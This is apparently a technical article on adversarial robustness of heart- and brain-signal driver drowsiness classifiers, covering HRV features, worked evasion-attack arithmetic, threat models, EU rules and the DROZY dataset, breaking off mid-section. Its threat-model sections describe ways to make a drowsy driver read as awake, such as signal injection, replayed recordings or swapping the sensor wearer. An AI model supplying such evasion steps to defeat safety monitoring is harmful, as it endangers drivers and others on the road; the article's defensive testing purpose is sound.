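# Adversarial robustness of driver drowsiness classifiers that use physiological signals

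## How drowsiness is read from the body, and what an evasion attack changes

A driver drowsiness classifier is a machine-learning model that estimates whether a driver is awake or drowsy. Some of these models use physiological signals, chiefly the electrical activity of the heart (the electrocardiogram, or ECG) and of the brain (the electroencephalogram, or EEG). Adversarial robustness is how well such a model keeps giving correct outputs when somebody deliberately changes its input, for instance to make a drowsy driver look awake.

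Most commercial systems watch the steering, the position in the lane or the driver's face. In *Adversarial Robustness and Feature Impact Analysis for Driver Drowsiness Detection*, Vitorino, Rodrigues and colleagues (2023) point out that driving measures reveal drowsiness only once the driving has got worse. In *Detecting driver fatigue using heart rate variability*, Lu, Sjörs Dahlman and colleagues (2022) note that steering no longer carries information about the driver when the car keeps its own lane. Heart and brain signals could help in both cases, but they also give an attacker something new to tamper with. Vitorino and colleagues knew of no earlier test of heart-rate-based drowsiness models against faulty or malicious input. There is still little direct evidence, mainly their study and one on brain signals.

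### From heartbeat to warning

Each heartbeat produces a sharp voltage spike, the R wave, which electrodes on the chest or in the steering wheel can pick up as part of an electrocardiogram (ECG). An optical sensor in a wristband can detect the same beat by shining light into the skin and recording the pulse of blood, a technique called photoplethysmography (PPG). In Kundinger, Sofra and Riener (2020), *Assessment of the Potential of Wrist-Worn Wearable Sensors for Driver Drowsiness Detection*, the wristband took 64 samples a second, or one about every 16 milliseconds, while the medical ECG took 1,000, or one every millisecond. Movement also disturbs PPG more than ECG.

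Software then finds the beats. Duverger, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Vigilance While Driving*, filtered the ECG to make the R waves stand out, ran a peak detector and measured the time from each peak to the next. That time is the RR interval. An interval of 850 ms corresponds to 60,000/850, or about 71 beats a minute. Detectors miss beats and invent them, so the group threw out intervals shorter than 500 ms or longer than 1,500 ms, along with any that lay more than three standard deviations from the rest of the recording. (When a paper writes NN instead of RR, it means the "normal" intervals that survive such cleaning.)

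The software then divides the series of intervals into windows. Vitorino and colleagues tried windows of 60 to 210 seconds, each overlapping the previous one by half, so 120-second windows produce a new classification every minute. The software computes summary numbers, called features, from each window (31 in their study). The classifier uses these features to label the window "awake" or "drowsy", and a further rule determines when a series of labels triggers a warning. Published scores generally measure the accuracy of the labels, not of the warnings.

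An attacker can alter either the recording itself (signal space) or the row of numbers computed from it (feature space).

### The features

Heart rate variability (HRV) is the variation of the RR intervals over a window. The intervals are $RR_1, \dots, RR_N$, their mean is $\overline{RR}$, the successive differences are $d_i = RR_{i+1} - RR_i$, and the mean difference is $\bar d$. The last column of the table gives each feature's value for a toy window of five intervals (820, 840, 900, 880 and 810 ms).

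| Feature | Formula | What it measures | Toy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDNN | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum (RR_i-\overline{RR})^2}$ | Overall spread of the intervals | 34.6 ms |
| RMSSD | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum d_i^2}$ | Typical size of the beat-to-beat change | 48.2 ms |
| SDSD | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum (d_i-\bar d)^2}$ | Spread of the beat-to-beat changes | 48.2 ms |
| NN50 | Number of $d_i$ larger than 50 ms in either direction | Count of large changes | 2 |
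| pNN50 | $100 \times \mathrm{NN50}/(N-1)$ | Share of large changes | 50% |
| SD1 | Standard deviation of $(RR_{i+1}-RR_i)/\sqrt2$ | Short-term variation | 34.0 ms |
| SD2 | Standard deviation of $(RR_{i+1}+RR_i)/\sqrt2$ | Slower variation | 32.5 ms |

Some programs divide by one less than the count, which makes little difference over a hundred beats. SD1 and SD2 come from the Poincaré plot, which plots each interval against the next. The points form an elongated cloud along the diagonal, and SD1 is the cloud's width and SD2 its length. SD1 therefore equals SDSD divided by √2, and for a long window SD2² is close to 2·SDNN² − SDSD²/2. Because the features are related in this way, an attack that changes only one of them may produce values that no series of heartbeats could have.

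The LF/HF ratio needs a different calculation. The software treats the intervals as a signal in time and estimates how much of its variation falls at each frequency $f$, the power spectrum $S(f)$. It then divides the power in a low band by the power in a high one:

$$\mathrm{LF/HF} = \frac{\int_{0.04}^{0.15} S(f)\,df}{\int_{0.15}^{0.40} S(f)\,df}$$

with frequencies in hertz. The slowest rhythm in the low band takes 25 seconds per cycle, so a one-minute window holds little more than two cycles of it. This is why Kundinger and colleagues follow a cardiology guideline that recommends two to five minutes for frequency features.

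EEG features apply the same idea to the voltage at the scalp. Theta power is the integral of the EEG spectrum from about 4 to 8 Hz, and alpha power is the integral from about 8 to 13 Hz, though the exact limits vary between laboratories. Researchers often take the logarithm of these powers, or divide them by total power to reduce the effect of a loose electrode or a thick skull.

### Two yardsticks for drowsiness

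To train a classifier, someone has to label which windows were drowsy. On the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), drivers rate their own sleepiness from 1 to 9, with higher numbers for greater sleepiness. Duverger and colleagues count 7 and above as sleepy. In the psychomotor vigilance task (PVT), which doesn't rely on self-report, the subject repeatedly responds to a signal as fast as possible, and the experimenter records the reaction times and the lapses, usually defined as responses slower than 500 ms.

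In a laboratory study by Duverger and colleagues, twelve young adults stayed awake through a 30-hour protocol and drove a simulator every two hours. Between the first and last drives, their mean rating on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS) rose from 4.25 to 7.75, and their mean reaction time, available for eleven of them, rose from 292 to 353 ms. The two measures agreed under this extreme sleep loss. They agree less well in ordinary driving, where people misjudge their own state, so Vitorino and colleagues based their labels on reaction times. The psychomotor vigilance test (PVT) measures reaction time, but nobody can take it while driving, so the label comes from before or after the drive.

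### Why drowsiness shows in the heart and brain, and how firmly

Two branches of the autonomic nervous system adjust heart rate. The sympathetic branch raises it during alertness or stress, and the parasympathetic branch lowers it at rest. The parasympathetic branch also acts fast enough to change the time between one beat and the next, largely in step with breathing. RMSSD, SD1 and the high-frequency band measure this variation. So as a driver relaxes towards sleep, heart rate should fall and beat-to-beat variation should increase.

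Of the two changes, the slower heart rate has the stronger evidence. In their review of 18 studies, Lu and colleagues found a lower heart rate under fatigue in five of the six that examined it. *Exploring Neuro-Physiological Correlates of Drivers' Mental Fatigue Caused by Sleep Deprivation* reports that the mean fell from 69.9 beats a minute when eleven drivers were rested to 61.8 when they were short of sleep. But the effect is not universal, since Duverger and colleagues found that the mean interval between beats lengthened only from 776 to 800 ms, which was not statistically significant.

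The evidence on SDNN is less inconsistent than Lu and colleagues say. In their table, four studies report a rise under fatigue, one found no change, and the only study that found a fall had two participants. Duverger and colleagues have since reported another rise, from 69 to 83 ms. Results for LF/HF are more divided, with four studies in the same table reporting a rise and three a fall. The usual explanation is that drivers who fight sleep activate the sympathetic branch of the autonomic nervous system, while those who give in to it do not. Lu and colleagues doubt the physiology behind this explanation, because low-frequency power reflects both branches and other influences too.

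A single window is still hard to classify. The 14 ms rise in SDNN that Duverger and colleagues found is small next to the 43 ms spread between rested people, so one person's rested value is often higher than another's tired one. *Heart Rate Variability for Driver Sleepiness Classification in Real Road Driving Conditions* (2019) studied 86 drivers in real traffic. Nearly all of its 24 HRV measures differed between levels of sleepiness, but the classifier reached a mean accuracy of only 61% over three classes and did worst on the severely sleepy. Duverger and colleagues' best model reached 91% on people it had not seen in training, but they compared only the first and last drives of the protocol and warn against reading the result as drowsiness detection on the road. *Cardiac indices of driver fatigue across in-lab and on-road studies* (Musicant, Richmond-Hacham and Botzer, 2024) is more encouraging.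 It pooled 39 studies and found significant effects for many cardiac measures, often more clearly on the road than in simulators, though only two of the on-road studies had attempted classification.

The link between physiological signals and drowsiness seems real across groups but weak for individuals. This matters for robustness because, where the drowsy and awake classes overlap, many drowsy signal windows lie close to the decision boundary, and a small perturbation is enough to make the classifier label them awake.

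Brain signals measure drowsiness more directly, because falling asleep is itself a change in brain activity. In the textbook account, alpha waves are strong in relaxed wakefulness, especially with the eyes closed, and fade as sleep begins and slower theta waves take over. Alpha power can therefore rise as an alert driver becomes drowsy and then fall as the driver nods off, so a classifier cannot assume that higher alpha power always means more drowsiness. The fading is regular enough that one driving study, described by Lu and colleagues, used it to date the onset of the first sleep stage. However, brain signals are difficult to record in practice. *A systematic review of physiological signals based driver drowsiness detection systems*, by Saleem, Siddiqui and colleagues, cites an earlier review of 47 articles on consumer EEG headsets, which favoured spectral features such as alpha and theta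 power but found the cheap devices unreliable.

### How the model families decide

A support vector machine separates the two classes with a boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest training windows on either side. In a linear model the boundary is flat, and the model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results into a score and uses the sign of the score to pick the class. A kernel, which is a function that measures the similarity between two windows, allows the boundary to curve. The score is then a weighted sum of the new window's similarities to certain training windows, called support vectors. In both cases the score usually changes smoothly as the features change, so an attacker can use its slope to decide how to alter them.

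A k-nearest-neighbours classifier stores the training windows instead of fitting a boundary, and labels a new window by a vote among the k closest to it. A feature with values in the thousands would dominate the distance over one that runs from 0 to 1, so Vitorino and colleagues first rescaled every feature to the same range. To get a drowsy window classified as awake, an attacker has to change its features until most of its nearest neighbours are awake windows. The change needed may be small if a few stray awake windows lie among the drowsy ones.

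Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether SDNN is above 72 ms, and outputs a number. Training adds the trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. XGBoost and LightGBM, the two versions that Vitorino and colleagues tested, differ mainly in how they grow a tree. XGBoost grows it level by level, while LightGBM splits wherever a further split helps most. The total score changes only when an input crosses a threshold, and a tiny change that crosses several can have a large effect. Because the score has no slope to follow, an attacker must search by trial and error.

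A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result, and the last layer gives a score for each class. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the error. A network can take raw EEG directly, with early layers that slide short filters along the recording and learn their own features. Because every step is differentiable, anyone who knows the weights can calculate how the score changes with each sample of the input.

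### An evasion attack in numbers

An evasion attack leaves the trained model alone and changes what goes into it. Formally it is a constrained search. Given a classifier $f$ and a drowsy window $x$, the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ such that

$$f(x+\delta)=\text{awake} \quad\text{and}\quad \delta \in \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker can or may make. If the search succeeds, $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example. Everything depends on $\Delta$: without it the task is trivial, since an attacker could simply replace the window with one from a wide-awake driver.

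Take an invented linear classifier with two features. Heart rate has a mean of 70 beats a minute and a standard deviation of 5; SDNN has a mean of 60 ms and a standard deviation of 20. Let $h$ and $v$ be the two features in standard deviations from their means, and let the classifier report "drowsy" whenever

$$s = -0.6\,h + 0.8\,v > 0.$$

A drowsy driver produces a window with a heart rate of 67.5 and an SDNN of 70 ms. This gives $h=-0.5$, $v=0.5$ and $s=0.70$, so the system correctly classifies the driver as drowsy. If an attacker can move each feature by at most 0.6 standard deviations, the best attack under these weights is to raise heart rate and lower SDNN by the full amount, which lowers the score by 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.8) = 0.84. The new window has a heart rate of 70.5, an SDNN of 58 ms and a score of −0.14, so the system reports an awake driver. With a limit of 0.4, the attacker can lower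 the score by at most 0.56, to 0.14, so no attack can succeed. The limit at which the best attack brings the score to exactly zero is 0.5.

The fast gradient sign method does the same to a neural network. In one step, it changes every input by the same amount, using the local slope instead of fixed weights to choose the direction. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) lists it among the attacks that require full knowledge of the model.

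Random noise of the same size is much less effective than an attack. If each feature moves by a random amount between −0.6 and +0.6 standard deviations, only about 1.4% of draws move this window across the decision boundary, because both features have to move almost as far as possible in the right direction. The difference grows with the number of features. With 18 features of equal weight and independent noise, the worst-case shift is about seven times the standard deviation of the random shift. A model that tolerates sensor noise may therefore still fail under attack, so a noise test cannot replace an adversarial one.

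Poisoning is another kind of attack, which Wu and colleagues define as contaminating the training data before the model is final. In the example, enough drowsy windows falsely labeled "awake" might move the learned threshold from 0 to 0.8. The original window, with its score of 0.70, would then be classified as awake without being altered.

### Scores before and after an attack

Drowsy is the positive class here. A true positive (TP) is a drowsy window that the model calls drowsy, a false negative (FN) is a drowsy window it misses, and a false positive (FP) is an awake window it calls drowsy. Then

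$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

Recall is the share of drowsy windows the system detects, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one with drowsy as the positive class and one with awake, so the rarer class counts as much as the common one.

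Scoring conventions differ between papers. Kundinger and colleagues treat "non-drowsy" as the positive class and write F2 for the drowsy class. Accuracy, the share of all windows classified correctly, can mislead. In their tests on drivers absent from the training data, the best ECG model reached 78.9% accuracy, but no ECG model scored above 0.37 on the drowsy class. Vitorino and colleagues say they use macro F1 but print the formula for ordinary F1, so it is slightly unclear what they averaged.

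The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended output. A reported rate needs to state which inputs were counted. Wu and colleagues report a 74% success rate for an attack on an ECG classifier, counting only recordings that the model had classified correctly before the attack. Including inputs that the model already got wrong would count its own mistakes as successful attacks.

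Suppose a test set has 20 drowsy and 80 awake windows, and the model detects 15 of the drowsy ones and raises 10 false alarms. An attacker then changes the model's output from drowsy to awake on 9 of those 15 detected windows, and later on all 15.

| | Clean | 9 of 15 flipped | 15 of 15 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | – | 60% | 100% |
| Recall, drowsy | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Precision, drowsy | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0 |
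| F1, drowsy | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| F1, awake | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Macro F1 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

In the last column, the system no longer detects any drowsy windows, yet macro F1 is 0.41 and accuracy is 0.70 because the attacker did not alter the awake windows. A macro F1 of 40% under attack can therefore mean that the system misses every drowsy window, and only the recall on drowsy windows shows this.

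## Deciding who might attack, where, and which error matters

A robustness test starts from a threat model, a written description of who might change the input, where they could change it before it reaches the classifier, what they know, and which wrong output they want. The threat model determines the set $\Delta$ of permitted changes. A driver who can only loosen an electrode has a very different $\Delta$ from an engineer who can rewrite the feature table, so a test result for one does not reliably predict the result for the other.

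### Who might want a wrong reading

The most obvious attacker is a driver who wants no warnings, but this driver rarely needs to attack the classifier in a private car. In the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) does not let drivers switch off the drowsiness warning system, but it allows carmakers to let them mute its warnings until the next start. A driver has more reason to deceive the classifier when the readings go to someone else, such as an employer who logs how often each truck driver gets an alert. This driver has hours alone with the sensor and full control of the body wearing it, but probably knows nothing about the model.

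An attacker who enters the vehicle network through the diagnostic socket or the car's mobile connection can read and alter messages between the car's computers, and may have studied an identical car beforehand. The motive is harder to identify, but it might be to harm a particular driver, or to embarrass or blackmail a manufacturer.

Wearables involve people whom the carmaker does not supervise. *Innovative Driver Monitoring Systems and On-Board-Vehicle Devices in a Smart-Road Scenario* (Visconti, Rausa and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that passes data by Bluetooth between a wristband, a smartphone and the car's central computer. Whoever controls the wristband's firmware or the phone app can change the readings before the car receives them, and a single malicious or faulty update could reach every user at once.

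Most wrong readings will probably come from sensor faults rather than attacks. In one experiment that Visconti and colleagues review, electrodes built into the seat measured heart rate reliably on rural roads, but in town the driver's movements spoiled the signal. In another, a camera measured the pulse from the driver's face with an average error of 4.3 beats a minute. That is more than the 2.5 beats a minute by which the best attack on the previous section's invented two-feature classifier had to change heart rate, though the attack also had to change SDNN by 10 ms. Unlike that attack, faults occur at random, so they need a separate test that uses disturbances recorded from real sensors.

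### Where the input can change

| Entry point | What the attacker controls | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Skin contact | The sensor's position and pressure, the driver's breathing, or whose body wears the sensor | Roughly how an alert heart differs from a drowsy one |
| Sensor electronics | A disturbance added to the voltage or light reading | The type of sensor, and how the software filters the signal and finds beats |
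| Wireless link | The recording or the RR intervals in transit | The data format, and a way past pairing and encryption |
| Stored features | Each number in the feature table separately | The feature list and its scaling, and a way into the software |
| Model output | The label or the warning message | The message format, but nothing about the model |

A driver who breathes differently changes RMSSD, SD1 and high-frequency power together and cannot set them independently. An attacker who rewrites the RR intervals has much more control, but the features remain consistent because the software still computes them all from a single series. Only an attacker with access to the stored features can make them inconsistent. The table also includes changing the model's output because this is often the easiest route, although it is not an evasion attack, since the input stays the same.

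Attacks on the sensor electronics use physical signal injection, in which the attacker creates interference that the sensor picks up, instead of tampering with its software. An electrode lead can pick up electromagnetic interference, and an optical pulse sensor responds to stray light as well as to light that has passed through skin. Heart signals at the skin measure about a millivolt and brain signals far less, so the electronics must amplify them strongly, which also amplifies interference in the same frequency range. However, the attacker has to be close and can usually only add to the driver's heartbeat signal, not remove it. Many perturbations that are easy to write into a data file therefore can't be produced at the sensor.

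A threat model should specify how much the attacker knows separately from where the attacker gets in. According to Wu and colleagues, a white-box attacker may be an insider or the model's designer testing the worst case, while a black-box attacker may be someone who bought the product. The buyer can feed it many inputs, record its outputs, train a substitute model on them, and craft attacks against the substitute, hoping they transfer to the product. A public EEG model might also serve as the substitute. Someone who has read the feature list in a published paper but has never seen the trained model is a gray-box attacker.

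### Missed drowsiness and false alarms

When the model classifies a drowsy driver as awake, the driver may get no warning. This causes harm only if the driver would have heeded the warning, and the attack has to keep working for as long as the drowsiness lasts. Suppose an attack independently flips each drowsy window to "awake" with 60% probability, and one "drowsy" label is enough to trigger a warning. The chance of no warning over ten drowsy windows is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. Overlapping windows and stricter alarm rules would both raise that chance, so the attack success rate per window is not a direct measure of missed warnings.

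When the model classifies an awake driver as drowsy, the driver gets a false alarm, and under the same simple rule one flipped window is enough to cause it. False alarms also occur without an attack, and they add up because drivers are awake most of the time. At one classification a minute, a false-positive rate of 5% produces six false alarms in a two-hour trip. People respond less to alarms that are usually wrong, as happens with hospital monitors, and a driver who has a mute button may well use it. An attacker could therefore defeat the true warnings by provoking false ones until the driver ignores or mutes the alarm.

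The two errors need separate scores. The truck driver in the example above gains only when drowsy windows are classified as awake, so a tester simulating this attacker should alter only the drowsy windows and report the recall on them. A saboteur might prefer either error, so the tester should also alter the awake windows and report how many become false alarms. Wu and colleagues distinguish targeted attacks, which aim at a particular wrong class, from non-targeted ones, which accept any wrong class. With two classes, each window has only one wrong label, so the two kinds of attack differ only in which windows the tester alters.

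### Why not simply silence the alarm?

An intruder who can rewrite stored features can probably also block the warning message or raise the alarm threshold, so calculating a perturbation to prevent the alarm seems like wasted effort.

One reply is that deceiving the system is easier to conceal than disabling it. EU drowsiness rules require a constant visual failure signal when the system detects a fault that stops it from meeting its requirements, and a covered sensor can count as such a fault. Unplugging a sensor may therefore trigger the signal, whereas a plausible false heartbeat would not. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, also summarises a proposal for crash recorders to store whether the drowsiness warning was on or off. After a crash, the record might then show "off" if the driver had switched off or muted the system, but would presumably show "on" if the system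 had been deceived. This reply is weaker when the intruder controls the whole network, since they may be able to forge both the failure signal and the crash record.

Many attackers cannot reach the alarm itself. A truck driver can reach the chest strap, and the maker of a phone app can reach the readings, but both may lack access to the vehicle's warning system, so they have to act through the input. Even then, they may not need an adversarial example. The driver could put the sensor on an alert passenger, and the app could send an earlier recording from when the driver was alert. A calculated perturbation is worthwhile only when the system checks for such swaps or the attacker cannot replace the whole signal.

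These tests are still useful without an attacker, because searching for the smallest change that flips the model's classification of each window shows a designer how much room for error the model has. A model with very little room may also fail under some unlucky combination of sensor faults. The result measures that margin and doesn't estimate how likely an attack is. I think the objection does show that feature-space attacks are not a realistic crime in a car.

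 The heart-rate study by Vitorino and colleagues, which alters features directly, is more useful as a measurement of margin.

### Attacks built from stolen brain recordings

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (Tapal and Bagley, September 2026) tests what an attacker can do with a stolen EEG recording. It studies systems that recognise people by their brain signals, so its evidence about drowsiness classifiers is indirect. The attacker has one person's recording and tries to make the system accept it as another, enrolled person's. The attacking program receives only the system's decision to accept or reject each attempt. Over 1,000 rounds, it tries eight kinds of alteration, such as adding noise, blending two recordings or mixing one electrode's signal into another's, and it increasingly uses those that succeed with little distortion.

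In the six public datasets, people watched rapidly flashed stimuli, imagined hand movements or rested. Tapal and Bagley set the threshold to reject about 10% of genuine users. With resting recordings, the system accepted the wrong person's unaltered recording 81 to 90% of the time, and the attack lowered that rate by 3 to 5 percentage points. With flashed stimuli, it accepted the wrong person's unaltered recording 10 to 11% of the time, and the attack raised that rate by 3 points on one dataset and 5 on the other. With imagined movements, the same attack succeeded at most about 5% of the time. Another attack, which trained a stand-in for the authentication system, reached 11% on one of the imagined-movement datasets, mostly because of six of the 20 participants.

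The attack achieved nothing on resting recordings, even though acceptance rates after the attack were highest there. A drowsiness test therefore also needs baselines measured without the perturbation. The tester should report how many drowsy windows the model already misses, and how many pass as awake when they are replaced with an unaltered awake recording. The second figure will often be high, because it is close to the model's ordinary accuracy on awake windows. A perturbation that does no better than this replacement adds little to the threat.

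The percentages themselves do not apply to drowsiness classifiers. Tapal and Bagley rescale their features to remove overall magnitude, which they associate with fatigue and changing electrode contact, but a drowsiness classifier may depend on that information. They list falsifying a mental state, including attention, as a separate threat and leave it for future work.

Their 1,000 rounds would also take much longer in a car, nearly 17 hours of driving at one classification a minute. The driver sees only the warnings, not each label. An attacker with a second copy of the device on a workbench could work much faster, so a threat model should state how many attempts the attacker gets and what output they see after each one.

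### Writing the threat model down

The table sets out two threat models, one for a truck driver whose employer logs alerts from a wristband, and one for a designer who wants to know the worst case.

| | Truck driver with a wristband | Designer's worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | RR intervals, through a modified phone app | Stored features |
| Knowledge | Black-box | White-box |
| Permitted changes | Intervals that a heart could produce | Each feature within a stated limit |
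| Error sought | Drowsy read as awake | Both errors, in separate runs |
| Attempts | One a minute, with only warnings visible | Unlimited, with scores visible |
| Simpler alternative | Replaying an awake recording | None, since there is no real attacker |
| Result to report | Recall on drowsy windows, and missed warnings per trip | Recall and false-alarm rate at several limits |

The row for the simpler alternative is easy to leave out, but whether an attack is worth defending against often depends on it. If the truck driver's app can replay old data unnoticed, an authenticated link between wristband and car will help more than a more robust classifier. The authentication would have to start inside the wristband, because protecting only the radio link would not stop the app from replaying old data.

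### What cars use now

EU law favours the steering and lane measurements that most cars on sale rely on. Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, the general safety law for new vehicles, defines a drowsiness warning as a system that assesses the driver's alertness by analysing vehicle systems. Cameras have spread with a separate requirement to warn distracted drivers. That requirement applies to new vehicle types from 2024 and to all new vehicles from 2026 (Council of the European Union, 2023). According to Biometric Update's *New EU vehicle safety rules create tailwind for biometric driver monitoring*, the second stage began on 7 July 2026, and Volvo, Nissan and BMW use monitoring technology from the supplier Smart Eye. *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* (Shu, 2026) calls in-cabin cameras and sensors a critical requirement under the new rule.

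Heart and brain sensors for detecting drowsiness are still mostly confined to research. Visconti and colleagues review sensors in seats, seatbelts, necklaces and wristbands, but no production car is well documented as using an ECG or EEG for its drowsiness warning. The closest commercial products are wearables for professional drivers, such as the EEG headband that the Australian company SmartCap developed for mining and haulage. A successful attack on a heart-rate classifier therefore shows a risk in a possible design, but it isn't evidence about the steering-based system in an ordinary car.

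### The EU drowsiness and distraction rules

The European Commission's drowsiness regulation has applied since July 2022 to cars, vans, buses and trucks that can exceed 70 km/h. The vehicle's drowsiness warning system must warn the driver at level 8 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale ("sleepy, some effort to keep awake") and may warn at level 7. The manufacturer tests the system on at least ten people, who normally rate their own sleepiness about every five minutes during the test.

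A system passes if its average sensitivity is above 40% or if the lower bound of a 90% confidence interval is above 20%. On the open road, these thresholds fall to 35% and 17.5%. Sensitivity is the same ratio as recall, but the manufacturer counts warnings and missed events instead of windows, and averages the ratio across participants. A warning counts as correct if the rating just before or after it is 7 or higher, whereas a miss generally requires a rating of 8 or higher, which makes the thresholds a little easier to reach.

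This is a low standard for judging robustness. If an attack removed two-fifths of the correct warnings from a system with 75% sensitivity, its sensitivity would fall to 45%, which is still above the pass mark. The criteria also set no limit on false alarms. A system that sounded every five minutes regardless of the driver would score 100%, although it would conflict with the regulation's general duty to avoid or minimise errors in real driving.

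The regulation permits physiological measurements only as a secondary input, to support an analysis of how the vehicle is moving or how the driver is handling it, so a classifier that used only heart rate could not meet the requirement. Falsifying the heart signal would leave the steering or lane measurement unchanged, and the effect on the warning would depend on how the carmaker combines the two. Manufacturers may, however, use EEG as the reference measure of drowsiness in their validation tests. They must list every input for the technical service that examines the system, but the service does not pass the secondary ones on to the approval authority, so it is harder to rule out that some car already uses a heart signal as a secondary input.

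The drowsiness regulation requires systems to work in normal operation without "biometric information", including facial recognition, but does not define the term. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023), which became Regulation 2023/2590 on distraction warnings, define biometric personal data as data that allow or confirm the unique identification of a person, and accept cameras as long as the system does not identify the driver. Under that definition, a heart-rate reading used only to judge sleepiness would be allowed. It is uncertain whether the same definition governs the older drowsiness regulation, but a complete ban on bodily data would be hard to reconcile with that regulation's explicit mention of physiological measurements.

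The distraction rules require a warning when the driver has looked down, roughly towards the lap or the lower dashboard, for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more. At lower speeds, down to 20 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. Difficult conditions can add 1.5 seconds to either limit. Depending on what the manufacturer offers, the driver may switch off the warning or the whole system, but it comes back on at the next start. Unlike the drowsiness regulation, these rules specifically require manufacturers to minimise false positives.

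Similar rules are spreading beyond the EU. A UN regulation based on the EU drowsiness text was adopted by a vote of 35 to 0 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*, 2026). The same session also adopted a regulation on distraction, and its new regulations are expected to enter into force on 20 October 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Status and entry-into-force of UN Regulation proposals*, 2026).

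### Rules on manipulated input

Neither EU warning regulation includes a test with manipulated sensor data. The closest provisions cover tampering with the equipment. Manufacturers must explain how they protect the failure signal against simple unauthorised modification, unless inspectors have another way to check the system. Inspectors must also be able to verify the software's integrity during periodic inspections, where the vehicle's technology allows it.

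UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, requires the manufacturer to assess the risks to a vehicle type, put proportionate protections in place and test them. Its annex of example threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor, and replacing a genuine sensor with an unauthorised one. The regulation covers a heart sensor built into a car. A wristband sold separately does not need approval under it, but the carmaker has to consider the wristband's connection to the vehicle. The regulation sets no minimum score for a classifier under attack.

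Carmakers commonly use ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary engineering standard, to support compliance with Regulation 155. Carmakers that follow it identify what needs protection, trace possible attack paths, rate how feasible and how damaging each would be, and decide what to do about the risk. A threat model like the truck driver's would fit into that analysis if the wristband were part of the vehicle system or connected to it. ISO/PAS 8800, also voluntary, covers the safety of AI components in production vehicles. It would apply to a built-in drowsiness classifier that counts as safety-related, but it mainly addresses unsafe errors in the AI component, so it is more relevant to sensor faults than to deliberate attacks.

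Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. The article does not apply directly to systems that fall under vehicle type approval, because the Act places Regulation 2019/2144 among the product laws that keep their own procedures. Lawmakers must instead take the Act's requirements into account when they write certain later vehicle rules.

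A fatigue wearable outside type approval could be regulated differently. The Act's recitals exclude fatigue detection from "emotion recognition", which closes one route to high-risk status. But if an employer used the readings to monitor and evaluate drivers' behaviour, the device might fall under the Act's employment category, and its provider would then have to meet Article 15.

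## Preparing data, labels and a clean baseline

A robustness test compares a model's clean score with its attacked score, so an inflated clean score distorts the result. Suppose a model detects 80% of drowsy windows when the test reuses drivers from the training data, but only 50% when the drivers are new. An attack that flips a quarter of the detected windows would reduce detection to 60% for the reused drivers and 37.5% for the new ones. For the new drivers, most of the misses would occur even without the attack.

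Near-copies of a test window in the training data may also change the attack success rate. They may surround the window and make its prediction hard to flip, or the model may have fitted its boundary so tightly around them that a tiny change is enough. A flawed test can therefore overstate or understate robustness. In the extreme case, a model that calls every window drowsy is useless but looks perfectly robust, because no perturbation can change its output.

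### The DROZY recordings

The heart-rate attack study used the University of Liège's *DROZY*, a public database of 14 healthy young adults (11 of them women) who stayed awake for 28 to 30 hours. *The ULg Multimodality Drowsiness Database (called DROZY) and Examples of Use* (Massoz, Langohr and colleagues, 2016) describes three sessions per person: between 10 and 11 in the morning after a normal night's sleep, between 3:30 and 4 the next morning, and shortly after noon that day. Each session consisted of a ten-minute reaction test, with no real or simulated driving, while electrodes recorded heart activity at 512 samples a second, along with brain activity, eye movements and muscle tone.

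DROZY's participants were really sleepy, which *A Realistic Dataset and Baseline Temporal Model for Early Drowsiness Detection* (2019) counts as an advantage over data sets in which people only act drowsy. The paper also notes that DROZY lacks some sessions. According to the University of Liège, backup failures destroyed data from five of the 42 planned tests and a sixth never took place, leaving 36 complete sessions. Participants 7 and 9 have no rested session, and participant 12 has only a rested session.

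Several conditions besides sleep loss changed between sessions. The experimenters turned the lights off for the second and third tests and refitted the electrodes after the first. They banned coffee only from noon on the first day, so some participants may have had caffeine before the rested test. The time of day also changed, and heart rate follows a daily rhythm. A classifier could use any of these differences to separate rested sessions from later ones without detecting drowsiness. Refitting the electrodes affects raw voltages more than RR intervals, but darkness, caffeine and time of day can all affect the heartbeat itself.

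### Self-ratings or reaction times

DROZY offers two sources of labels. Each participant gave one sleepiness rating on the KSS just before each test, and the test recorded every reaction time. The rating is simple to use, but it describes the moment before the recording, and Massoz and colleagues point out that people judge high levels of sleepiness better than medium ones. Researchers also have to choose a cut-off, usually between 6 and 7, and some drop the ratings next to it, which makes the task easier by removing the cases that are hardest to classify.

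Vitorino and colleagues, who chose reaction times, took each person's first session as a baseline, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and converted every later reaction time $t$ into a Z-score:

$$z=\frac{t-m}{s}$$

A reaction counted as abnormally slow if $z$ was above 3. If most reactions in a session were abnormally slow, the whole session was labelled drowsy.

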